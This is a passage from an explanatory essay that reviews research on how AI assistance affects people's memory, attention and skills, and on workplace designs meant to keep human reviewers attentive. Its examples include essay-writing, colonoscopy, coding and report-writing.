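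Members of the ChatGPT group also used the tool in different ways. Some used it only for grammar or translation, but Kosmyna and colleagues describe the group's work by the third session as mostly copying and pasting, with minimal editing. That is closer to delegation than to co-writing. People are unlikely to be able to quote sentences they pasted in without reading closely, so the results are weaker evidence about writers who work through each paragraph with the AI.

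Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, which swapped the tools. Nine had used ChatGPT and now wrote without it, and the other nine had used no tools and now had ChatGPT. Each wrote about a topic they had chosen before. Seven of the nine now writing alone correctly quoted what they had written, compared with one of the nine now using ChatGPT. Recall therefore depended on the tool people were using that day, and three earlier sessions with ChatGPT hadn't stopped its former users from remembering what they wrote themselves. However, only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three of their earlier topics, while all nine of the others did.

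The pattern for ownership was less clear than for recall. In the first session, fewer search users than ChatGPT users claimed the whole essay as their own, but three ChatGPT users and no search users said that none of it was theirs. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) notes that a low ownership figure may be accurate, since someone who copied half an essay should claim only half of it. The paper also objects to treating the answers as evidence that people felt less in control of their thinking.

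Bodei and colleagues describe an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which more AI support lowered writers' cognitive load and improved their texts, but also lowered their motivation and sense of authorship. Bodei and colleagues also describe studies in which students who went back and forth with the AI wrote better and felt more like the author than those who used it minimally. This back-and-forth takes effort, and some of that effort seems to make the text feel like the writer's own.

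A weak sense of authorship can also make checking harder. Bodei and colleagues cite a study by Zindulka and colleagues in which people who worked with AI became worse than a control group at remembering where ideas came from. Suppose the analyst's report mentions that a competitor has opened near one of the shops. She can leave this in if she heard it from the client, but she needs to look it up if the AI suggested it. A week later she may not remember which it was, and she is likely to trust the sentence if she thinks it is hers.

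### What brain connectivity can show

The most publicised result of the essay study came from the headsets, which Kosmyna and colleagues used to estimate how strongly the signal at one electrode influenced the signal at another. This connectivity, as they call it, was strongest and most widespread in people who wrote without tools, weaker in those who used a search engine, and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. Many readers took this as proof that AI makes people stupid. The researchers' *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* asks journalists not to use words like "dumb" or "brain rot", which don't appear in the paper.

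Stanković and colleagues estimate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that the paper reports up to 1,000 separate analyses of electrode pairs without making clear how it corrected for running so many. If there were no real differences, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still come out significant at the usual threshold.

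They also question the paper's count of "significant connections". A connection was significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the count doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was. In one frequency band (beta), ChatGPT users had more of these connections than people without tools.

Even a reliable difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna says that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. Her paper attributes one drop in connectivity to people getting used to the setup, which it calls "consistent with a neural efficiency adaptation". Stanković and colleagues add that low connectivity could reflect a change of strategy, shifts in attention or low motivation.

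The groups' brain signals were also likely to differ because the groups were doing different things. Someone who writes alone spends 20 minutes finding and wording ideas, while someone with ChatGPT spends part of that time prompting, reading and pasting. Lower connectivity is reasonable evidence that writing with ChatGPT was a different mental activity. It can't establish by itself that these writers put in less effort, but together with the copying and the poor recall, it makes that plausible for many of them.

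Only the fourth session bears on lasting effects. When the former ChatGPT users wrote alone, their connectivity rose but stayed below the no-tools group's peaks in its second and third sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues see this as a sign of under-engagement, part of what they call "cognitive debt". But this was the former ChatGPT users' first unaided essay in the study, and their connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's had been in its own first session. They were also returning to a familiar topic, which might draw on different mental resources, the neuroscientist Adam Green told Scientific American. Connectivity also rose in the people who switched to ChatGPT, the opposite of what one would expect if using it simply made the brain less active. Only nine people switched in each direction, so all of these comparisons are weak evidence.

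The study also can't show whether anyone learned less, because quoting a sentence tests memory for wording, and a student can understand an argument without being able to recite it. The interviewers asked participants to summarise their main points, which would have been more informative, but Stanković and colleagues note that the paper doesn't report the answers. Measuring learning requires testing what people can do without the AI, as researchers did in a trial of developers learning a new software library.

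## What happens to skills that workers stop practising

When a machine takes over most of a job, people usually keep the cases it can't handle. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people most need practice for these cases, but the machine has taken that practice away. Operators normally switch to manual control because something has gone wrong, and they will probably need to do something unusual to fix it. At that moment, they should ideally have more skill and a lighter workload than average.

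Suppose the analyst writes 100 reports a year, and 5 of them involve something odd, such as a shop that closed mid-month or sales records that contradict each other. If she writes them all, she does about 19 ordinary reports before each odd one. If an AI agent writes the ordinary reports, she writes only the odd ones, about one every ten weeks.

Bainbridge thought that both physical skills and knowledge would suffer. Physical skills lose their fine timing, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", a line quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018). Such an operator may overcorrect the process in one direction and then the other, so that it swings back and forth. Knowledge becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and operators need it to work out how to handle faults they have never seen before.

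### Losing a skill, never learning it, and not noticing

People often use "deskilling" for several different problems, which Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) separate in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. Experts who stop practising a skill may lose it (skill decay). Beginners who always have help may never acquire the skill, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats as the more awkward problem for employers. Both groups may fail to notice, because their results stay good for as long as the AI works.

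A surgeon who hasn't operated for two years knows she is out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI that points out landmarks and suggests techniques may not notice her skills fading, because her operations keep going well. She still practises the task, but not all of the thinking it used to require. Similarly, beginners who use AI can outperform those who don't while learning less, and this goes unnoticed until the AI is unavailable.

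Macnamara and colleagues also distinguish lost skill from complacency and automation bias. A worker's lost skill is still missing once the machine is gone, whereas their excessive trust in it ends. The distinction matters for interpreting studies, because people can do badly without AI for either reason.

According to a 2024 theoretical paper, AI is likely to cause more skill decay than older automation such as autopilots, because it takes over more of the thinking and thinking skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. The paper's best evidence came from aviation, and it described no known research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

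### Pilots and accountants

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the physical and mental parts of flying separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The level of automation ranged from automated flight to flying by hand from the raw instrument readings. The researchers counted significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course.

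According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, even the pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. In Macnamara and colleagues' summary, they lost track of where the aircraft was and what to do next, failed to make planned changes along the route, and didn't always recognise or handle instrument failures. Research from the 1970s found a similar pattern in pilots returning from a break.

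Physical control therefore seems to last better than Bainbridge feared, perhaps because it resembles riding a bicycle. This offers little reassurance to office workers, since nearly all the work an AI takes over from the analyst is mental. She would probably still remember how to make a chart but might forget what to check when two sales records don't match.

Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen pilots, and didn't test them at the start of their careers. Some of the thinking tasks may be harder than holding an aircraft level, so the pilots might never have been very good at them. But they had trained to fly by hand, so lack of practice is a reasonable explanation.

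Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to automate the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm removed the software, it found that its staff no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how, as the accountants relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, to whether its output was right and to keeping up their own knowledge. Their skills faded, so they had to rely on the software even more. Neither the staff nor their managers noticed the decline, because the accounts still got done.

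The study covers only one firm, though, and the researchers reconstructed what happened from people's accounts instead of testing their skills over time. The software also followed fixed rules, unlike today's AI. Case studies like this can't easily show whether workers lost a skill or never learned it, since an accountant who joined after the firm automated the work may never have known how to do it.

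### Fewer adenomas found without AI

Researchers can measure doctors' skill at colonoscopy during ordinary work. The doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. An AI system can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

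*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and after the centres introduced AI. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the same 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years of experience, still did some examinations without it.

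| | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in examinations without AI was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients, compared with about 184 expected at the earlier rate. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination didn't change.

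In the months after doctors started using the AI, they found more adenomas with it than without it, but no more than they had found unaided a few months earlier (last row of the table). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI, by comparing doctors using it with doctors whose unaided work had already become worse because of it.

Because the study compares two periods, anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres filled the open appointments with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

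The patients differed too. Those examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. Younger patients should have fewer adenomas and men should have more, but adjusting for age and sex left the fall almost unchanged. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so no adjustment could fully account for differences in why patients were examined.

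Chance could also have inflated the starting rate. The centre with the highest rate before AI, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. If a few lucky months had pushed its rate up, the rate would have dropped anyway (statisticians call this regression to the mean). The study didn't include similar centres that never introduced AI, which could have shown how much rates fell for other reasons. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

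Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget what they had learned over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. Such a habit could carry over to days without AI, then disappear soon after the AI was removed for good.

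### Did later studies find the same?

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when the AI is removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

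| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but using it didn't make them measurably better at finding polyps on their own.

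Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the Polish doctors' decline was real, it may therefore have been temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), fits this explanation less well. It found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a centre that used AI in half of its examination rooms throughout. But the doctors could have improved for other reasons during that time, which would have hidden a loss.

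The results might also conflict because the researchers counted different things. The Norwegian trial ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas, which are usually larger, as before. Both results could be right if AI makes doctors less thorough mainly in looking for small growths, though neither study tested this.

The Norwegian trial isn't conclusive either. Pedersen and colleagues didn't randomise the order of the phases, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors also gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which should have improved their results and could have masked some skill decay. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise.

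A much larger American study is relevant to the suspicion that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals and randomised whole facilities. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that didn't. AI use can't easily explain poor results at facilities that didn't have it, so the benefit was probably real. The study doesn't show how well doctors who had used AI would have done without it.

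*Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review of clinical reasoning, classes the Polish result as a signal, a result that suggests a hypothesis to test. That label seems right, and the later studies make a lasting loss look less likely. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) write that detection fell when doctors "returned to unaided practice after periods of AI assistance". This describes the Norwegian trial better than the Polish study, but the Norwegian trial found no significant fall.

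### Developers learning a new library

The doctors already had the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI stops people from acquiring a new one. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned half of the programmers to use an AI assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, then took a quiz without AI.

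The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, though everyone in it finished both tasks. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it could have saved them.

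The gap was largest on debugging questions, which required people to find and diagnose errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library works. They also rated their learning higher than the AI users did. So on average people had some idea of how much they had learned, which is more encouraging than Macnamara and colleagues would predict.

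More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience. An experienced programmer is still a beginner with an unfamiliar library, so missed learning isn't only a problem for young employees.

The trial doesn't prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", a conclusion that some readers drew and that Goedecke examines in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. The AI group wasn't slower, and a quiz about one library, taken after at most 35 minutes of working with it, can't measure general ability or what people remember months later. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to stop and learn. But many people work under similar pressure in their jobs.

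Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| What they did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
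| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Twelve people used the AI partly or wholly to understand the library, and they averaged about 69% on the quiz, close to the 67% of those who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Only access to AI was random, and participants chose how to use it, so this gap doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who already understood this kind of programming might both ask good conceptual questions and do well on the quiz. People whose code kept failing might have turned to the AI for debugging because they were already lost. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

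The comparison suggests that how much people interact with the AI is a poor guide to how much they learn. The people who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code sent it between 5 and 15 messages and took the longest, but learned the least. The two people with the highest scores worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything, except that they asked about the code afterwards.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than the chat assistant did, because people using agents don't even have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

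### What engineers at Anthropic noticed

People who use AI all day may be the best placed to notice slow changes in their own skills. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Some worried about losing skills they no longer used, and about missing what they used to learn by accident.

One engineer said that when you debug a hard problem yourself, you read a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer doesn't build that model. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions from memory, but now has to ask the AI.

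One engineer compared the growth of trust in Claude to using Google Maps. He first used Maps only for routes he didn't know, then for the last mile of routes he mostly knew, and eventually for his daily commute. The comparison also shows how people can stop practising a skill without deciding to.

People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may erode those skills. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried more about losing the ability to supervise Claude than about no longer being able to code alone. Some engineers therefore do a task by hand now and then to keep their skills.

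The earlier formula shows how the paradox could affect the analyst. Suppose she loses 300 minutes to a missed error. While she catches 70% of the AI's errors, a report takes her 42.2 minutes on average, compared with 60 by hand. If her skill fades until she catches only 30%, the average rises to 63.8 minutes, which is slower than writing by hand at her old speed. But her writing has probably become slower too. If a report now takes her 90 minutes by hand, using the AI is still faster, and comparing the two current times won't reveal that her skills have declined.

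The survey answers weren't anonymous, and the employees were describing their own company's product. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply. Still, those who admitted to losing skills had little reason to exaggerate, and their accounts of how it happened are more informative than a count of how many were worried. The accounts don't show how much skill anyone had lost, because nobody tested it.

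### The case for letting skills go

Many engineers weren't worried about losing skills. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and managed a computer's memory by hand. Higher-level languages took over most of this work, and few people would want to go back. One engineer told Anthropic that the idea of getting rusty assumes coding will someday return to the way it was. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". A third had lost only minor ones, such as making charts.

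Macnamara and colleagues partly accept this argument. They agree that people may not need to keep a skill if AI becomes almost perfect at the task, but they think medicine is different because new diseases and unusual injuries will keep appearing. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, so fewer skills are probably worth keeping now, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

Whether a skill can safely lapse also depends on how much warning people will have before they need it. The analyst can spend an afternoon relearning how to make a chart while the client waits, but a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position can't relearn navigation in the air. The comparison with assembly language works only for skills that people no longer need even to check the work. Programmers rarely have to inspect the output of a compiler, the program that translates their code for the machine.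 But the analyst has to judge whether an AI's explanation of falling sales is right, which takes much the same knowledge as writing one.

People can also use AI to learn new skills. Engineers at Anthropic said they now worked confidently outside their specialties, and one found that testing ideas quickly had sped up learning. A senior engineer was sad to get fewer questions from junior colleagues, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

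But workers can do new kinds of work with AI without learning to do it themselves. One engineer who usually works on the parts of software that users don't see built a complex user interface with Claude. When the designers praised it, the engineer replied, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data science with AI but could no longer do it when they lost access. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on.

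Developers interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) valued AI for expanding their knowledge quickly. But using it to integrate a new technology into their software could leave them with a superficial understanding, and some felt less confident about using the technology on their own. There was a similar split in the Trio trial between people who used AI to understand the library and those who used it to finish the task.

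### What each arrangement leaves in practice

None of these studies compared reviewing, delegation and co-writing over months of ordinary work. The table is therefore an inference from what the analyst does in each arrangement:

| Skill | Reviewing | Delegation | Co-writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the report should cover | Little practice if the draft arrives unasked | A lot, all at the start | Some, throughout |
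| Finding the right figures | Only when she checks them | None, unless she checks | Some |
| Explaining why sales changed | Judges explanations but rarely has to think of one | None, unless she checks | Full practice if she thinks of her own before asking |
| Finding errors | Regular practice, if she looks | Practice on finished work, if she looks | Practice on one passage at a time |
| Writing | Editing only | None | Some |

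Of the three, reviewing may make the loss of skill hardest to notice, because the analyst still sees every report. Vaishya and Vaish worry about reviewing in the training of surgeons. Normally, a trainee examines a complicated fracture and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. If an AI provides the classification and plan first, the trainee may become very good at checking answers without learning to produce one. Unlike an experienced surgeon, the trainee can't compare the AI's plan with one of their own. The article is an editorial without new data, but the Trio results are compatible with it, since the AI users did worst, relative to the others, at finding errors.

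A reviewer who works out an answer before looking at the AI's practises much more of the skill than one who sees the AI's answer first. The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first did all the thinking they would have done without AI, plus some checking.

Workers who delegate get the least practice at the original work. The four programmers who had the AI write everything scored 39%, but this is weak evidence because there were so few of them and they weren't randomly assigned. Delegation does give people regular practice at specifying tasks and judging results, which are useful skills if agents are going to do most of the work. An analyst who already writes good reports may learn these skills quickly, while one who has never written a report would have to learn what a good one looks like from the agent's reports.

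Co-writing can preserve the most skill, but only if the person keeps doing the difficult parts. The consultants who did their own analysis and used AI for selected parts presumably kept their analytical skills in practice, while those who handed over nearly everything did not, though both used the same chat interface. The programmers who took the most turns with the AI scored lowest because they used those turns to have it solve their problems. If the analyst asks the AI why the northern shops did badly, she practises reading an explanation. To practise producing one, and to find out whether she still can, she could write her own and ask the AI what is wrong with it.

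## Changing the task to keep people attentive, and what that costs

Because training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, an employer can try changing the task to give people more reason to check the AI's output or to make its errors easier to spot. These changes take time or effort, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent enough errors.

### Handing the work back at intervals

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tried to reduce complacency by temporarily returning the automated task to people. Participants spent three 30-minute sessions in much the same flight simulation as in the 1993 experiment, doing two manual tasks while an automated routine monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only those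 who had been monitoring badly took it over. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups caught few of the machine's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task by hand for ten minutes caught significantly more afterwards. Regression to the mean can't explain the improvement in the group where everyone took over the task. Perhaps people who have just done a task by hand remember what a fault looks like and notice one more readily.

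The change meant people had to do three tasks manually instead of two for ten minutes. That extra work is manageable in a quiet period but dangerous in a busy one.

The experiment studied attention over 90 minutes. Over months, the same idea can be applied as scheduled practice without AI, which also targets skill decay. Suppose the analyst writes one report in ten by hand. It takes her 60 minutes, compared with an average of 31.4 with the AI and a quick check (in the earlier example), so the practice adds about 3 minutes per report, averaged over all ten. She could also have the AI write the same report and compare the two to see what each missed.

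What she practises matters as much as how often. The airline pilots who rarely flew by hand could still control the aircraft but had become worse at the thinking that flying requires, so an analyst who only retypes figures is practising the wrong part of her job. If all her practice reports are routine, she won't be ready for an unusual case like the shop that closed mid-month. One in ten is a guess, since neither the 1996 experiment nor the studies of skill decay show how much practice is enough. Practice is also easy to skip in a busy week unless her manager counts it as part of the job.

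### Planting errors

Airports counter the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that rarely appear, with software called threat image projection. It inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get a message at once telling them that the threat was fake if they raised the alarm, or that they missed it if they let the bag through. They therefore see threats much more often than passengers carry them.

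Real weapons are so rare that it is hard to measure whether planted threats help screeners find them, but the laboratory evidence is encouraging. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that several attempts to counter the prevalence effect had failed, but that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. They also found that rarity mainly changes how ready people are to say a target is there, not how well they can tell a target from clutter. Planted threats should therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms, which in an airport means opening more harmless bags.

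How often cases are planted probably matters a lot. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, too slowly to make cancer noticeably more common. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. Some of that difference may be because a false alarm in a test doesn't frighten a patient.

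An employer who planted errors in AI drafts would face some problems that airports don't. A fake gun appears only on a screen, but a false sales figure could reach the client, so the software would have to hold every report the analyst approves until it had restored the correct figure. The planted errors would also have to resemble the ones the AI really makes. If they were all wrong totals, the analyst would learn to check totals and keep missing false explanations. Someone would have to keep a record of the AI's real errors and revise the planted ones when the AI changes.

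Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 drafts in 100 contain a serious error and the analyst catches 40% of such errors. Her employer plants errors in another 8 drafts, and her catch rate for real errors rises to 70%, so she stops an average of 1.4 instead of 0.8. If a missed error wastes 300 minutes and repairing a caught one takes 30, catching the extra 0.6 saves 162 minutes. She spends 40 minutes on the planted errors, at 5 minutes each, and an hour on extra false alarms, so the employer saves about an hour overall. If planting errors raised her catch rate only to 50%, the employer would lose time.

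Employers can also plant errors to measure what share a reviewer catches, which may be the better reason to do it. Biro and colleagues used planted errors this way with doctors' replies to patients. But if managers use the results to punish reviewers, the reviewers have a strong incentive to flag everything.

### Questions that people must answer first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that reduce automation bias by making people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were just given the suggestion and an explanation, and the benefit was larger for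 people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best.

Those participants were judging one suggestion at a time. AI systems now often present a plan, a list of the steps they propose to take, before or alongside a long draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five such plans for writing tasks, each with the draft that followed from it. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step. After a first look, people did one of four things, depending on their group:

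- They clicked "Proceed".
- They picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in proposing it.
- They named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- They answered both kinds of question.

People accepted significantly fewer faulty plans and drafts after the question about assumptions than after the "what if" question, possibly because the question about assumptions gave them something to check. Suppose the AI plans to compare this month's sales with the same month last year. The analyst may realise, when asked about assumptions, that the comparison works only if the same shops were open in both years, which she can look up. If she is asked what would happen if the comparison failed, she may conclude only that the report would be worse.

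In the direct comparison, though, neither question did significantly better than the "Proceed" button. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is harder to interpret. In it, people who considered assumptions had less than half the odds of an accurate judgement compared with those who had no question. But compared with the unadjusted results, it also reverses the order of all four groups and shows people doing better, rather than worse, on the faulty plans. The most likely explanation is that the analysis coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round, in which case it supports the question about assumptions. Until someone confirms that, it's unclear whether asking about assumptions is better than asking no question.

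Overall cognitive load, measured with most of the NASA-TLX scales, didn't differ significantly among the groups (p = 0.39). This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that questions add no load. People rated a whole task, which could involve reading almost a thousand words of source material and a 500-word draft, so the effect of one extra question could easily be too small to detect. When people rated the questions themselves, they found the one about assumptions less demanding than the two together. They also found the pair more helpful, although it didn't make their judgements significantly more accurate. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said the "what if" question "interrupted my thought process".

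### Questions before the AI writes anything

A reviewer can also go wrong earlier, by asking the AI for the wrong thing. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment aimed at this mistake. The 297 participants each wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work for a consulting client. For the first brief, about half had to fill in two panels before the AI wrote a draft. In one panel, they answered questions about the message, the reader, the result they wanted and the scope. The other broke the task into parts and offered analyses to run, structures and points to consider critically. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

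| | Had panels for the first brief | Never had panels |
|---|---|---|
| First brief: minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| First brief: cognitive load, 1 to 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Second brief: minutes spent | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Second brief: cognitive load, 1 to 10 | 4.08 | 3.93 |

The panels improved the first brief by 0.29 standardised units, a small effect. People who had used them also wrote slightly better second briefs (0.21), with no significant difference in load and almost none in time. Their instructions to the AI were clearer and better organised. An AI graded the briefs, and human raters who read a fifth of them found a larger advantage in both tasks. However, the human raters saw the original formatting while the AI graded plain text, and people who had used the panels tended to write more headings.

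People with the panels found it harder to prompt the AI and keep track of their ideas, and they felt more rushed and annoyed. They didn't report significantly more mental demand from writing the brief, so the extra load didn't come mainly from harder thinking about the subject. In cognitive load theory's terms, much of it looks like extraneous load, and a better design might keep the benefit with less of the load. As in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people didn't enjoy what helped them. Those with the panels rated the AI as less helpful than the control group did.

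Eleven extra minutes is a lot for a small improvement in one brief, but if the habit lasted for ten briefs, the extra time would average little more than a minute each. Kewenig and colleagues tested only one further brief, in the same sitting, and 37% of the people who had used the panels still pasted the task's wording into the chat, compared with 44% of the others. Three days later, people who had used the panels were more likely to remember what they had written about (65% against 46% for the first brief), but only 159 participants answered the follow-up.

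Most of the questions were about goals and how to divide up the task, and few were about checking the result. The study is therefore evidence that reflection improves what people ask for. The study included no planted errors, so it can't show whether people became better at noticing when the AI was wrong.

### A rule for using AI together

Two colleagues who each work with an AI separately may never discuss the problem or hear what the other knows. Farach, Cambon and colleagues at Microsoft tested a rule meant to keep people talking (*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026). In their study, 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half of the pairs had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Microsoft's Copilot assistant write a draft from the transcript. The other pairs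 also had Copilot but could work however they liked.

Pairs who had to follow the protocol averaged 10.7 out of 22 for document quality, compared with 15.6 for the others. They were also more likely to produce no document (27% compared with 4%), yet they didn't rate the experience significantly worse.

Of the 165 people in the protocol group who reported what had happened, only 37 followed the rule. Another 77 couldn't meet, and 51 met but didn't use Copilot together. An employer who issues such a rule should expect some of the same trouble, so these failures are part of the result. But the pairs who did follow the rule averaged only 12.5, so technical problems probably weren't the whole explanation. The AI was writing from a conversation, without the pair's knowledge of their own department, and the conversation used up part of their half hour.

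There are other reasons to doubt the size of the gap. All the free pairs worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs in the afternoon. Tiredness alone could explain the gap only if its effect were about three times as large as the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research, but the afternoon session may also have had worse connections or more tired organisers. An AI graded the documents and tended to favour long ones. The free pairs wrote 740 words on average and the protocol pairs wrote 454, and adjusting for length shrinks the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3.

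The same afternoon group then received training that encouraged them to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the morning group learned about Copilot's features. Everyone was then asked to write a second document alone. The average scores, 18.1 and 17.3 out of 20, didn't differ significantly. More of the afternoon group got full marks (77% against 62%), but Farach and colleagues chose that comparison after seeing that most scores were at the maximum. More than half of the afternoon group submitted nothing, compared with 37% of the morning group, so the afternoon group's scores may be higher because its more motivated members stayed.

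The experiment shows that a rule about how people must work together can take up the time and attention it was supposed to improve, though the study didn't measure cognitive load or include deliberate errors. A company can check whether a rule has this effect by trying it with a few teams before imposing it on everyone.

### Reorganised jobs

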